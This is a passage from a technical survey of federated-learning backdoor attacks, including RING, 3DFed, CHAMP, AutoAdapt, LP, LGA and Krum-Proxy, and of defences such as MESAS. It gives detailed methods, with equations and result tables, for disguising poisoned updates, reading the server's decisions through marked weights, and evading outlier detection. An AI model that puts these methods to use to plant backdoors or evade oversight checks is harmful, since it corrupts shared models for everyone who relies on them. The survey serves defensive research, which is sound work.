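| DeepSight | 95.61 | 10.66 | 99.99 |
| Multi-Krum | 77.49 | 99.99 | 100.00 |
| FLAME | 69.25 | 11.36 | 99.99 |
| MESAS | 79.60 | 99.80 | 98.12 |
| FreqFed | 12.12 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| FLShield | 82.19 | 91.89 | 99.96 |

Resemblance to privacy noise cannot fully explain these results, because RING did better than malicious clients that added ordinary privacy noise. Li and colleagues also found that FLAME kept 92% of RING's updates but only 44% of the honest updates in the same rounds. When the malicious clients used ordinary noise, FLAME kept 37% of their updates.

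The distances between updates may explain Multi-Krum's results. Suppose privacy noise makes up most of each update and has a squared length of $N$. The squared distance between two honest updates is then about $2N$. If six colluders subtract their group's mean from their noise, each one's noise becomes slightly shorter, and the squared distance between a colluder's update and an honest one falls to about $1.83N$. For an update without noise, it is only about $N$. Multi-Krum would therefore favour clients that add too little noise. In the experiment, it kept 98% of the malicious updates without noise, 97% of RING's and 36% of those with ordinary noise.

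#### Why two colluders are too few

With two colluders, subtracting the mean leaves $\zeta_1 = (z_1 - z_2)/2$ and $\zeta_2 = (z_2 - z_1)/2$. These noises are exact opposites, with a cosine of −1, whereas independent noises are almost perpendicular. Each looks Gaussian on its own, but a server can detect the relationship by comparing them. Each also has half the variance of ordinary privacy noise. In a group of four, the cosine between two noises is about −0.33 and the variance is three-quarters of the ordinary amount.

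Li and colleagues give this as the reason pairs did badly in some tests. On MNIST, MESAS kept only 5% of a RING pair's updates but 47% of those from a pair with ordinary noise, which supports the explanation. RING's success rate there was 3.88% with two colluders and 93.46% with four. FLAME's results fit the explanation less well. On Sentiment-140, RING's success rate under FLAME rose from 24.86% with two colluders to 94.88% with four, but FLAME had kept only 1% of a pair's updates whether the clients used RING, ordinary noise or no noise. On MNIST, FLAME kept more updates from a RING pair than from a pair with ordinary noise.

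Larger groups are less conspicuous, but their noise cancels less well when the server removes some of their members. If $s$ of a group's $k$ updates remain, their noises add up to a vector with an expected squared length of $\frac{s(k-s)}{k}N$, compared with $sN$ for independent noises. The ratio of the two equals the share of the group that the server removed. If the server drops one of four colluders, the leftover noise, measured by squared length, is a quarter of what independent noises would leave, and if it drops two, half. RING therefore degrades gradually, unlike the cryptographic secret sharing that inspired it, in which a missing share can make the secret unrecoverable.

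#### Where RING fails

RING needs honest clients to add enough noise for it to imitate. When Li and colleagues raised the privacy budget on MNIST from 5 to 10, which reduced the noise, RING's success rate fell to 14.43% under Multi-Krum, 11.19% under FLAME and 10.88% under FreqFed. RING's success also depends on how the data is distributed. On Sentiment-140, a dataset of tweets, FLAME accepted most of RING's updates under one non-IID split but detected them effectively under another. The Sentiment-140 results are also weak evidence of a threat to useful models, because in the detailed tests the model was right only 53% to 67% of the time on a task with two possible answers.

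The colluders must also take part in the same round. When the server picked clients at random, RING still succeeded more than 97% of the time with 20% of clients malicious, and between 81% and 98% of the time with 10%. At 5% the success rate was lower and varied more between defences.

Li and colleagues considered three countermeasures aimed at the cancellation:

- The server can discard updates at random, so that some colluders' noises no longer cancel. In a test on MNIST this reduced main-task accuracy more noticeably than it reduced RING's success rate.
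- It can set a tight deadline, because colluders need time to exchange their noises. For one image network, Li and colleagues estimate that an honest client would need about 5.9 seconds and a colluder about 6.7. Real clients differ far more than that in computing power and connection speed, so a tight deadline would mostly exclude slow honest clients.
- It can add strong noise of its own after averaging. On MNIST this cut RING's success rate from 99.91% to 42.45%, but it also cut main-task accuracy from 88.24% to 11.18%, about the level of guessing.

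None of these looks for the negative correlation itself. When privacy noise makes up most of an update, pairs of honest updates should have cosines very close to 0, so a group of updates whose pairwise cosines are all clearly negative would be suspicious. But the colluders' backdoor training is similar, which raises their cosines and could hide the pattern.

### Reading the server's decision from the next global model

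RING uses the same method in every round, whether or not the server accepts its updates. 3DFed adapts, so it has to find out what the server did with each update. The server does not report this, but it sends out the new global model, which contains the updates it accepted.

The malicious clients therefore mark their updates by giving distinctive values to a few weights that ordinary training rarely moves and that hardly affect the model's output. Li and colleagues call these marks indicators. If the server averages a marked update into the global model, part of the mark appears in the next version. If the server rejects the update, the marked weights stay about the same. Li's survey explains that the attacker uses this to learn which malicious models the server accepted, then adjusts the constrained loss, the noise and the decoys before the next round.

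Feedback is why 3DFed can work without knowledge of the defence. Constrain-and-scale needed a formula for what the server's detector would flag as abnormal. An attacker with feedback can search for settings that pass using only a record of acceptances and rejections, even if it never learns whether the server measures lengths, angles or clusters. With several colluders, the attacker gets several results per round. But a rejection does not show which of the three disguises failed, so the attacker may need many rounds to find out.

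The search also requires the attacker to see the next global model before other updates blur the marks. Like DarkFed's forecast, the search works reliably only if the attacker has enough clients that the server selects at least one in almost every round.

Gan, Miao and Yang used a similar mark for a different purpose in *DataStealing* (2024). Their attacker is a single client that trains an image generator to reproduce private pictures when given secret triggers, so that someone can extract the pictures after the operator releases the model. The strength of the returned mark shows whether the server accepted the update and how much weight it gave it, and the attacker uses this to decide how far to scale up the next update. Gan and colleagues note that the estimate assumes other clients' training has a similar effect on the marked parameter, which is not always true with non-IID data. Under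 some defences the scaling factor swung back and forth between rounds, so they used the history of earlier decisions to steady it.

### Feedback from the backdoor itself (CHAMP)

An attacker can also look for traces of the backdoor instead of using marks. *Stealth by Conformity* (McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani, 2025) describes a version of this called Chameleon Poisoning, or CHAMP. It adapts membership inference, a privacy attack that uses a model's outputs to work out whether particular examples were in its training data.

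In each round, the malicious client trains six small reference models on its own data, three with some triggered examples and three without. It then trains a classifier to distinguish the two groups by the scores they give to triggered images. When it applies this classifier to the new global model, it obtains a value $v_t$ between 0 and 1, the share of triggered images on which the global model behaves like a poisoned one. The client averages this value over the last few rounds and uses the result, $\bar v_t$, to set its next training objective:

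$$\ell = \ell_{\text{backdoor}} + \alpha_t\,\ell_{\text{proximity}}, \qquad \alpha_t = 1 - \bar v_t .$$

The second term penalises distance from the last global model. If the backdoor seems absent, $\alpha_t$ is close to 1 and the client concentrates on camouflage. As the backdoor strengthens, $\alpha_t$ falls and the client poisons more aggressively. CHAMP needs no colluding clients, unlike 3DFed's noise masks and decoys.

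McGaughey and colleagues tested CHAMP on IID data with ten clients, one of them malicious. All ten took part in every round. The table compares CHAMP's attack success rates, in per cent, with those of plain data poisoning. AlignIns inspects the directions of updates, and RLR reverses the server's step on any weight where too few clients agree on the direction.

| Server's rule | Fashion-MNIST, plain | Fashion-MNIST, CHAMP | CIFAR-10, plain | CIFAR-10, CHAMP |
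|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0.2 | 99.8 | 3.1 | 100.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.4 | 99.2 | 1.4 | 83.0 |
| Bulyan | 0.0 | 96.1 | 0.8 | 82.1 |
| AlignIns | 0.2 | 98.4 | 2.5 | 33.6 |
| RLR | 29.9 | 99.8 | 26.2 | 97.4 |
| Median | 24.3 | 20.4 | 18.4 | 29.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 28.4 | 26.2 | 23.1 | 37.4 |
| RFA | 99.8 | 98.0 | 43.4 | 45.7 |
| FoolsGold | 98.8 | 98.6 | 47.0 | 47.5 |

CHAMP made the largest difference against rules that choose which clients to include. On CIFAR-10 it did better under Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan and RLR than plain poisoning did with no defence, which had a success rate of 50.6%. As with LIE, discarding honest updates can help the attacker because fewer remain to dilute the malicious ones. CHAMP added almost nothing under RFA and FoolsGold, which had barely hindered plain poisoning.

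These figures are higher than an attacker who does not know the defence could expect, because McGaughey and colleagues tried three distance measures in the proximity term and reported the best one for each defence. With cosine similarity, CHAMP succeeded only 2.5% of the time against Krum on CIFAR-10, compared with 100% for the other two measures. Those two shorten the update, which tends to place it near the centre of the honest ones, where Krum makes its selection. For an attacker who does not know the defence, they recommend Huber loss, which gives less weight to large differences. Using it throughout would have kept most of the gains in the table, but on CIFAR-10 the attack would have succeeded only 75.1% of the time against RLR and 34.0% against FoolsGold.

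The table also does not show how much of the gain comes from feedback. It compares the attack with plain data poisoning, which has no proximity term, so it measures the effect of camouflage and feedback together, and camouflage alone had already defeated several of these rules in earlier attacks. A more informative test replaced the classifier's output with the attack success rate measured on the global model. The client then got its updates accepted in fewer rounds than with the classifier, but kept camouflaging too heavily because the success rate rose slowly. The classifier detected the backdoor earlier, so the client could increase the poisoning sooner. The values of $\alpha_t$ settled at different levels for different defences, so a fixed setting would probably have suited some of them badly.

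CHAMP takes time to work. With Euclidean distance, its success rate against Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10 rose from 30.9% halfway through the 100 rounds to 88.9% at the end. A malicious client that the server selected only occasionally would get less feedback and have fewer chances to act on it. The camouflage also sometimes reduced accuracy on the main task. On Fashion-MNIST under Krum, accuracy was 81.7% with CHAMP and 88.2% with plain poisoning.

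### Denying or corrupting the feedback

A server must send clients the global model so they can train, but it can make the model less informative about what happened to any one update. McGaughey and colleagues found that the median and the trimmed mean do this. Both work weight by weight, so the server never accepts or rejects an update as a whole, and CHAMP's classifier could not make strong predictions. The same rules should interfere with 3DFed's indicators, since a median discards a distinctive value on a weight that other clients leave alone. But unclear feedback does not keep a backdoor out, because plain poisoning, which uses no feedback, succeeded between 18% and 28% of the time against these two rules.

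Noise in the global model could also hide a faint indicator. FLAME adds such noise, but 3DFed still succeeded almost every time against it in the DarkFed paper's tests, so that amount of noise either left the indicators readable or did not matter to the attack. Discarding updates at random, one of the countermeasures tried against RING, would mislead the attacker by causing rejections unrelated to the disguise. The server would again lose honest updates.

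*FL-WBC* (2021) proposes a defence that honest clients, rather than the server, apply during their own training. It argues that adaptive attackers cannot work around the defence because it depends on private data, on which clients the server picks next, and above all on the clients' random numbers, which nobody can predict. This is a good argument against an attacker who plans an update by simulating the defence, but it is weaker against one who tries an update, examines the next global model and tries again, because that attacker does not have to predict the random numbers.

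Feedback is most useful to attackers when the server applies the same test in every round. Yue and colleagues propose a server that chooses among several aggregation rules as training proceeds. They argue that each existing rule has a serious weakness and that attackers change tactics when they fail. Switching rules would also make each acceptance a poorer guide to the next round, although they did not design the server to mislead attackers. To test defences of this kind, they built an untargeted attack, Trapsetter, which did 5% to 15% more damage than earlier attacks.

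## Meeting several limits at once: constrained optimisation and layer-by-layer matching

CerP, DarkFed and CHAMP all disguise an update by adding penalties to the training loss, so the attacker has to choose how heavily to weight each penalty relative to the backdoor objective. CHAMP adjusts one such weight from round to round. But a server may check several properties against limits, sometimes separately in every layer of the network, and one weight cannot balance dozens of limits. AutoAdapt, a 2024 attack, replaces the weights with a method that searches for a model within every limit. Other attacks work on the layers one by one.

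### Where weighted penalties fall short

Constrain-and-scale, the oldest of these attacks, balances the backdoor against the disguise with a fixed weight $\alpha$. A lower $\alpha$ gives the disguise more weight. In *Automatic Adversarial Adaption for Stealthy Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, Krauß, König and colleagues (2024) argue that this attack is a poor model of a determined attacker, and that defences tested only against it look stronger than they are.

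Choosing $\alpha$ is difficult because the right value depends on the data, the network and the defence. The attacker has to train a model for each candidate value and compare the results. Pushing $\alpha$ towards zero to force compliance does not help, because tiny changes in the measured property then change the loss enormously and make training unstable.

Another problem is that the penalties are on different scales. Suppose an update exceeds the normal range of cosine distances by 0.2 and the normal range of Euclidean distances by 5. If the attacker adds the squares of the two excesses, the sum is 0.04 + 25. Halving the Euclidean excess lowers the sum by 18.75, while removing the cosine excess lowers it by only 0.04. Training will therefore mainly reduce the Euclidean distance and leave the cosine distance almost as suspicious as before.

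A penalty also pushes a measurement towards a single value, although most defences accept any value within a range. If honest updates have cosine distances between 0.4 and 0.5, an update at 0.45 is already safe. A penalty on the distance still pushes the distance towards zero, which weakens the backdoor for no benefit and may take the update below 0.4, outside the honest range.

Descriptions of attackers still commonly use fixed weights. *Beyond Passive Aggregation* (2026), which proposes a defence for decentralised federated learning, models the attacker with a single objective in which fixed weights set the trade-off among accuracy, backdoor success and evasion.

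### Limits in place of penalties (AutoAdapt)

AutoAdapt treats the disguise as a set of limits. The attacker first trains clean models on its own clients' data and records the lowest and highest value of each property the server measures. Each range gives two inequalities. For cosine distance, they are

$$\text{cos}_{\min} - \text{cos} \le 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{cos} - \text{cos}_{\max} \le 0 .$$

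Writing the left-hand sides as $h_1, h_2, \dots$, the attacker wants the lowest training loss $\ell_{\text{data}}$ for which every $h_j$ is zero or negative. Krauß and colleagues use the augmented Lagrangian, a standard method for such problems, and minimise

$$\ell_{\text{data}} + \frac{1}{2\beta}\sum_j \Big[\max(0,\ \mu_j + \beta h_j)^2 - \mu_j^2\Big].$$

The constant $\beta$ is the same for every limit, and each limit has its own multiplier $\mu_j$, which starts at zero and changes during training:

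$$\mu_j \leftarrow \begin{cases} \mu_j + \beta h_j & \text{if } h_j \ge 0,\\ 0 & \text{if } h_j < 0. \end{cases}$$

In the gradient of the bracketed term, limit $j$ pushes the model back with a force proportional to $\max(0,\ \mu_j + \beta h_j)$. Suppose the highest permitted cosine distance is 0.5, the model's distance is 0.7, $\beta$ is 10 and the multiplier $\mu_j$ starts at 0. The excess is 0.2, so the first push has strength 2, and the multiplier becomes 2. If the model does not move, the next two pushes have strengths 4 and 6, whereas a fixed penalty would have stayed at 2. Because the force grows for as long as the model exceeds the limit, even a limit whose excess is numerically small eventually affects the model.

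Once the cosine distance falls to 0.48, the model is inside the range. The standard method would lower the multiplier only gradually, from 6 to 5.8, and would keep pushing the distance down, possibly past the lower limit. AutoAdapt immediately sets the multiplier to zero, so the limit has no effect on training until the model breaks it again.

Krauß and colleagues say that AutoAdapt ensures a solution that meets all the limits. The mathematical theory doesn't guarantee this for neural networks, because its conditions for an optimal solution apply to convex problems and AutoAdapt departs from the standard method by resetting the multipliers. There may also be no backdoored model that meets all the limits. The evidence that AutoAdapt works is therefore experimental.

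The attacker also needs to know what the server measures and be able to write each measurement as a function that training can minimise. Krauß and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the server's code, while 3DFed's attacker does not need to know it.

### How many limits AutoAdapt could meet

Krauß and colleagues' main experiment had 20 clients, nine of them malicious. All 20 took part in every round and had IID data from CIFAR-10. The attack used Bagdasaryan and colleagues' semantic backdoor, triggered by green cars. The attacker measured the cosine and Euclidean distances between each local model and the global model, first for the whole model and then for each of seven layers of a ResNet-18 network. With an upper and a lower limit on each distance, the seven layers gave 28 limits.

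With one distance for the whole model, AutoAdapt met the limits within four to seven batches of training data. Meeting the full set of 28 limits took two to four passes over the data, and two of them remained slightly unmet. The total penalty was about 0.00001, too small for a typical outlier test to detect. The fixed-weight method worked in the simpler cases, but when each layer had its own range, at least one layer always fell outside its range. In the cosine test, that was the first convolutional layer, and a server could have removed the attackers by clustering clients on that layer alone.

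The paper reports that AutoAdapt is 15 times faster than using fixed weights. This compares one AutoAdapt run, which took 14.6 seconds, with nine fixed-weight runs, one for each value of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9, which took 229.1 seconds in total. A single fixed-weight run took 25.5 seconds. The AutoAdapt run also applied the limits only in the last of its ten passes. When AutoAdapt applied them in three passes, closer to what the 28 limits needed, it took 20.5 seconds and was 11 times faster than the nine runs combined.

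Krauß and colleagues then attacked four server rules: a simple clustering of clients by cosine distance, FoolsGold, Krum and Multi-Krum. Clustering removed a single honest client and kept all the attackers, and Krum and Multi-Krum selected only malicious models. In all three cases, backdoor accuracy in the new global model reached 100%. The attack also bypassed FoolsGold. However, each of these rules relies on one kind of distance. Krauß and colleagues explain how AutoAdapt might be used on FLAME and DeepSight, but they did not test it against either, or against MESAS, a six-metric defence that two of them had designed. Their experiments show that an attacker can satisfy many measurements at once, but not that it can defeat a defence that combines them.

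The conditions also favoured the attacker. Nine of the 20 clients were malicious, one more than Krum's guarantee allows. Because the data were IID, the attacker's clean models were a fair sample of honest ones, which LIE also depends on. Krauß and colleagues chose IID data as the harder case for the attacker, reasoning that non-IID clients would produce wider ranges and give it more room. When they tried non-IID data, AutoAdapt still met all the limits but, to their surprise, needed up to three passes. Wider ranges help the attacker only if it estimates them correctly, which is far easier with nine clients than with one or two.

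The method also tends to leave the adapted models at the edges of the permitted range, because the push stops as soon as a model enters it. A server that examined how the values were spread could flag nine clients with almost the same value at the edge of a range as suspicious. To avoid this, Krauß and colleagues suggest that the attacker could give its clients slightly different ranges.

### Changing only the layers that carry the backdoor (LP)

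An attacker could leave most layers honest instead of satisfying a limit in every layer. Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers* that a few layers often carry most of a backdoor. They trained a clean copy and a backdoored copy of a five-layer image network and swapped layers between them. Replacing one particular layer of the backdoored copy with its clean counterpart removed the backdoor, while replacing any other layer made little difference. Putting the backdoored version of that layer into the clean copy was enough to make the backdoor work. In larger networks, the backdoor may depend on several layers, usually among the deeper ones, which combine simple features such as edges into whole objects.

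Their layer-wise poisoning (LP) attack runs this test on the malicious client's own data. The client ranks layers by how far the attack success rate falls when it replaces each one with a clean version. It then copies poisoned layers into the clean model in that order until the backdoor works nearly as well as in the fully poisoned model. The submitted model takes only these layers from the poisoned model and the rest from an average of the malicious clients' clean models, which places the rest near the centre of the honest clients' layers. The attacker also simulates the server's selection and poisons fewer layers if it would reject the update.

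A control experiment by Zhuang and colleagues separates getting a malicious update past the defence from planting the backdoor. They compared the LP attack with a version that poisoned the same number of layers, chosen at random from the non-critical ones. The table gives the results, in per cent, for IID CIFAR-10 data with FLAME as the defence.

| Network | Attack | Malicious updates accepted | Attack success rate |
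|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | All layers poisoned | 16.58 | 2.58 |
| VGG19 | Random non-critical layers | 98.5 | 3.36 |
| VGG19 | Critical layers (LP) | 100 | 83.86 |
| ResNet-18 | All layers poisoned | 0.17 | 3.33 |
| ResNet-18 | Random non-critical layers | 98.5 | 46.48 |
| ResNet-18 | Critical layers (LP) | 100 | 89.90 |

FLAME accepted almost every update in which most layers were honest, whichever layers the attacker had poisoned. On VGG19, the accepted updates were harmless unless the poisoned layers included the critical ones. On ResNet-18, poisoning only non-critical layers still produced a backdoor success rate of 46.48%, so the backdoor in that model is less concentrated in the critical layers than the term "critical" suggests.

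Higher acceptance also has diminishing returns. In another test on ResNet-18, with non-IID data, averaging the clean layers and adapting the number of poisoned ones raised the share of accepted updates from 51.8% to 93.0%, but raised the attack success rate only from 87.6% to 90.7%.

Later attacks have kept the idea and changed how they choose or treat the layers. *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning* (2026) uses the same substitution test. *POLAR* (2025) chooses layers by reinforcement learning, because the choice is discrete and so provides no gradient for ordinary training. *Eliminate Distance Differences Induced by Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines selective training with clipping.

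### Matching the length of every layer (LGA)

Leaving most layers honest throws away whatever those layers had learned about the backdoor. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning via Adaptive Layer-wise Gradient Alignment*, poison every layer and limit the length of each one separately. Their attack, LGA, takes its limits from the previous global update, which any client can calculate by subtracting one global model from the next. If $\Delta_{\text{mal}}^{(l)}$ is layer $l$ of the malicious update and $\Delta_G^{(l)}$ is the same layer of the previous global update, the attacker multiplies the malicious layer by

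$$S_l = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\|\Delta_G^{(l)}\|}{\|\Delta_{\text{mal}}^{(l)}\|}\right).$$

The malicious client shrinks each layer that is longer than the reference length to that length and leaves the others unchanged. It does this after every pass over its data, then continues training from the shortened update. Despite the name "gradient alignment", the formula matches only lengths and does not turn any layer towards the global update.

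A two-layer network shows why separate limits can preserve more of a backdoor. Suppose the previous global update had lengths 4 and 3 in the two layers, for a total length of 5. The malicious update has lengths 12 and 3.5, for a total of 12.5.

| | First layer | Second layer | Whole update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous global update | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Malicious update before scaling | 12 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
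| One limit for the whole update | 4.8 | 1.4 | 5 |
| One limit per layer | 4 | 3 | 5 |

A single limit multiplies the whole update by 0.4. The second layer was only slightly too long, but it loses 60% of its length because the first was far too long. Separate limits give the same total length but leave the second layer at 3 instead of 1.4. They also bring the first layer within its own limit, whereas under the single limit it remains too long and could fail a test that examines layers individually. Separate limits therefore strengthen the attack if the second layer carries the backdoor, but weaken it slightly if the first layer does, because they leave that layer at 4 instead of 4.8.

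Yang and colleagues measured layer lengths in VGG19 and found that the ratio between malicious and honest updates varied from layer to layer, so a single factor would shorten some layers more than necessary. They then compared one limit for the whole update with a separate limit for each layer, using non-IID CIFAR-10 data. Under FLAME, the server accepted 90% of the malicious updates in both cases, but backdoor accuracy was 45.79% with the single limit and 97.46% with the separate limits. The separate limits therefore preserved more of the backdoor in this test without getting more updates accepted. On ResNet-18 the gap in backdoor accuracy was smaller, with 85.32% for the single limit and 98.16% for the separate limits.

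The high acceptance rate needs an explanation, because scaling a whole update does not change the angles that FLAME's clustering compares. Without scaling, FLAME accepted only 1% of the malicious updates. One possible explanation is that the scaling is repeated during training, so each further pass starts from a shorter update and can take a different direction. Another is that the server compared whole models instead of updates, since a short update leaves a model close to the global one and therefore close in angle to the others. Yang and colleagues do not test which is responsible.

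#### LGA compared with the LP attack

The main experiments ran for 300 rounds, with ten of the 100 clients selected in each. Exactly one of the ten was malicious in every round, so the attackers could not collude. The malicious client trained for six passes and the honest ones for two. The table gives average backdoor accuracy, in per cent, over the last ten rounds on CIFAR-10 with VGG19 and non-IID data. Each LGA figure is a mean of five runs. Multi-Metrics combines three distance measures, and DnC removes outliers along the directions in which updates vary most.

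| Server's rule | Plain poisoning | LP attack | LGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 97.70 | 90.56 | 96.16 |
| Multi-Krum | 5.99 | 76.41 | 95.98 |
| FLAME | 7.75 | 78.89 | 97.46 |
| Multi-Metrics | 7.04 | 84.61 | 94.55 |
| DnC | 3.68 | 93.57 | 96.94 |
| FLTrust | 42.45 | 96.60 | 96.74 |
| RLR | 95.65 | 91.61 | 97.39 |

LGA's advantage over the LP attack is large under Multi-Krum and FLAME and small under DnC and FLTrust. RLR hardly hindered plain poisoning, so it is a weak test of either disguise. On CIFAR-100, a harder task, the LP attack reached only 61.87% even with plain averaging, compared with 96.70% for LGA. This supports Yang and colleagues' view that poisoning only a few layers weakens the attack, although Zhuang and colleagues found the LP attack stronger than plain poisoning in their CIFAR-10 tests without a defence.

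On VGG19, Multi-Krum accepted 63% of the LP attack's updates and 56% of LGA's, and Multi-Metrics accepted 80% and 60%. LGA's backdoor was more effective under both rules despite fewer accepted updates, so each accepted update must have contributed more to it. The rules also accepted LGA's updates more often than honest ones. FLAME accepted 90% of the malicious client's updates and 60% of the honest clients'.

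The choice of reference may explain part of this. Averaging shortens updates, so a client that matches the previous global update sends a shorter update than a typical honest client, which helps it under Multi-Krum as it helped CHAMP. The match could also expose the attacker, because LGA scales each overlong layer to exactly the reference length. The server knows that length too, so it could look for updates whose layers match it exactly. An attacker could avoid this check by making the layers slightly shorter, with little effect on the attack.

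FLAME also made the model much less accurate on its main task in these experiments. Under the LGA attack, VGG19's main-task accuracy was 63.46% with FLAME and 81.81% with plain averaging. Under plain poisoning, which FLAME blocked, accuracy was still only 58.07%. An operator would probably not accept this loss, and might loosen the defence or switch it off.

LGA also works with tuned triggers. In the same paper, CerP alone reached 29.84% under FLAME, and 99.64% after Yang and colleagues added layer-wise scaling. A3FL rose from 94.87% to 99.87%. CerP was designed for several colluding clients, so a setting with one malicious client per round may not have suited it. Still, its improvement suggests that the lengths of individual layers had made the update detectable, or that CerP's own penalties had weakened it.

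LGA, like DarkFed's forecast, needs global models from consecutive rounds. When Yang and colleagues let the malicious client take part only once in five rounds, LGA remained effective, but the LP attack lost nearly all its effect under Multi-Krum and FLAME.

### An attack designed for Krum's selection rule

LGA uses the same limits whatever the server measures. Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Bypassing Krum*, take the opposite approach and train the update to win Krum's own selection. Their attacker knows that the server runs Krum or Multi-Krum but cannot see the honest updates or the scores. It has labelled data similar to the honest clients' data and uses them to train six clean reference updates under varied conditions. It then estimates its Krum score from the distance to the references nearest its own update $\Delta$:

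$$\hat s(\Delta) = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{r \in N_q(\Delta)} \|\Delta - \Delta_r\|^2 ,$$

where $N_q(\Delta)$ contains the $q$ closest references.

The attack, Krum-Proxy, first trains the backdoor without disguise. A second stage adds penalties for a high estimated score, an unusual length and distance from the most central references, and a final step pulls the update closer to those references if it is still too far away. Subramanian and colleagues fixed the penalty weights after preliminary runs, so the attack depends on the manual search that AutoAdapt was meant to replace. Separating the stages reduces the conflict between the terms. When everything was trained together, main-task accuracy fell below 75% in 22 of the rounds after the backdoor had taken hold, compared with three for the full attack.

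They tested a small image network with 100 clients, ten per round, three of them malicious, which is within the number Krum can tolerate. The table gives final attack success rates on CIFAR-10, with main-task accuracy in brackets, both as percentages.

| Server's rule | Scaled backdoor | Constrain-and-scale | Krum-Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 98.52 (92.17) | 100 (92.73) | 95.64 (94.43) |
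| Krum | 7.91 (84.00) | 75.99 (71.31) | 100 (91.79) |
| Multi-Krum | 5.35 (94.44) | 99.54 (92.99) | 99.74 (93.09) |

Krum-Proxy showed a clear improvement only under Krum, where it also preserved main-task accuracy much better. Under Multi-Krum, an attack from 2018 did just as well by the end of training, even though Krum-Proxy raised the share of malicious updates that Multi-Krum included from 20.7% to 58.3%.

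Krum-Proxy raised the number of rounds in which Krum chose a malicious update from 9 to 29 out of 100. Three of the ten clients in each round were malicious, so random selection would have picked a malicious update in about 30 rounds. Malicious updates were therefore about as likely to be chosen as honest ones. This was enough for the attack to succeed because Krum adopts a single update without averaging it with others, which is also why A3FL had succeeded with only two selections. Averaging several accepted updates would reduce the effect.

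Other results apply to imitation more widely. The backdoor's success depended more on knowing what a range of honest updates looks like than on knowing Krum's formula. When Subramanian and colleagues removed the estimated Krum score from the objective, the average success rate over 100 rounds fell only from 88.07% to 86.17%, although main-task accuracy became less stable. Replacing the varied references with a single one lowered the success rate to 76.12%. The attack also reached 97.65% under the trimmed mean, which it was not designed for, but there was no simpler attack for comparison, so this may reflect a weak defence more than a good disguise. Subramanian and colleagues did not test a clustering defence or one that combines several metrics.

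*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests defences against an attacker with more information than any attacker described above. This attacker knows the server's rule and its settings, and sees every honest update before sending its own. With one to four malicious clients out of 20, it defeated 13 defences that either relied on a single approach or combined several without accounting for the gaps between them. Other defences therefore share Krum's weakness against an attacker who plans for them. The same attacker failed when the server followed Krum, FLAME or Multi-Metrics with a second step, briefly retraining the global model on a small clean dataset. Fenaux and colleagues argue that an update close enough to honest ones to pass the first step plants a backdoor weak enough for the second to remove.

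## Defences that use more statistics or finer ones

AutoAdapt and LGA succeed by matching honest updates on the properties that a server measures. Defenders have responded by measuring additional properties that are harder to match, or by measuring only the parts of a model where a backdoor is likely to be. All the defences in this section examine only the numbers in an update and do not run the submitted model on data.

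### Six linked metrics (MESAS)

Krauß and Dmitrienko (2023), in *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations*, argue that earlier defences looked strong because their authors had never tested them on an attacker who adapts to several metrics at once. They define a strong adaptive attacker, who controls just under half of the clients, knows the code the server runs and trains with the loss

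$$\ell = \alpha\,\ell_{\text{data}} + (1-\alpha)\,(\lambda_1 \ell_1 + \lambda_2 \ell_2 + \dots).$$

Here $\ell_{\text{data}}$ covers the main task and the backdoor, and each $\ell_j$ penalises an abnormal value of one metric. The attacker sets the factors $\lambda_j$ once, at the start, so that all the terms start out equal to the largest one. If $\ell_{\text{data}}$ is 10 and the two penalties are 1 and 0.0001, the factors are 10 and 100,000. The attacker may also scale the update, or copy some layers from a model trained honestly. This attacker is still weaker than AutoAdapt's, because the factors stay fixed during training.

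Krauß and Dmitrienko tested defences in a single round on CIFAR-10, where nine of the 20 clients were malicious. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. In the last column, the attacker did not adapt to the defence, but the clients held random amounts of data from randomly chosen classes.

| Server's rule | Last layer copied from an honest model | Length matched to honest models | Very uneven data |
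|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 63.54 | 83.74 | 77.37 |
| Krum | 93.14 | 89.90 | 89.07 |
| FoolsGold | 63.54 | 1.85 | 76.03 |
| FLAME | 88.80 | 84.53 | 79.17 |
| FLTrust | 45.54 | 74.71 | 81.61 |
| MESAS | 1.95 | 1.85 | 2.37 |

FoolsGold failed in the first column because it compares only the last layer, which the attacker had made honest. Matching the length reduced main-task accuracy under plain averaging to 49%, compared with 64% without malicious clients.

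#### How MESAS uses its metrics

MESAS, their own defence, calculates six metrics for each local model $L_i$, both for the whole model and for every layer.

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| COS | Cosine distance between $L_i$ and the global model $G^t$ |
| EUCL | Length of the update, $\lVert L_i - G^t\rVert$ |
| COUNT | Number of weights that increased |
| VAR | Variance of the weights in $L_i$ |
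| MAX | Largest change to any weight |
| MIN | Smallest change to any weight that changed at all |

The server then filters the clients in a loop:

1. For each metric, it finds the median and measures how far the values above and below it lie from it. Honest values should spread about equally on both sides.
2. It compares the two sides with three statistical tests, one for a difference in means, one for a difference in variances and one for any difference in distribution. It also looks for values more than three standard deviations out.
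3. If a test gives a significant result, the server splits the clients into two clusters by that metric and marks the smaller cluster as malicious.
4. After checking every metric, it removes the marked clients and starts again, until no test is significant.

Repeating the loop lets MESAS remove several different attacks in one round. The tests are also meant to avoid removing honest clients when nobody is attacking, whereas a rule that always splits the clients into two groups would remove some of them.

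Krauß and Dmitrienko chose metrics that interfere with each other. Scaling an update to correct its length also changes the angle between the local and global models. An attacker who corrects the variance by giving a few weights extreme values also changes the MAX or MIN metric.

COUNT can distinguish local models that COS, EUCL, VAR, MAX and MIN cannot. Suppose the global model is (10, 10, 10) and two clients' updates are (2, −1, −1) and (−2, 1, 1). The clients moved every weight in opposite directions, but their local models have the same values for those five metrics. COUNT is 1 for the first client and 2 for the second.

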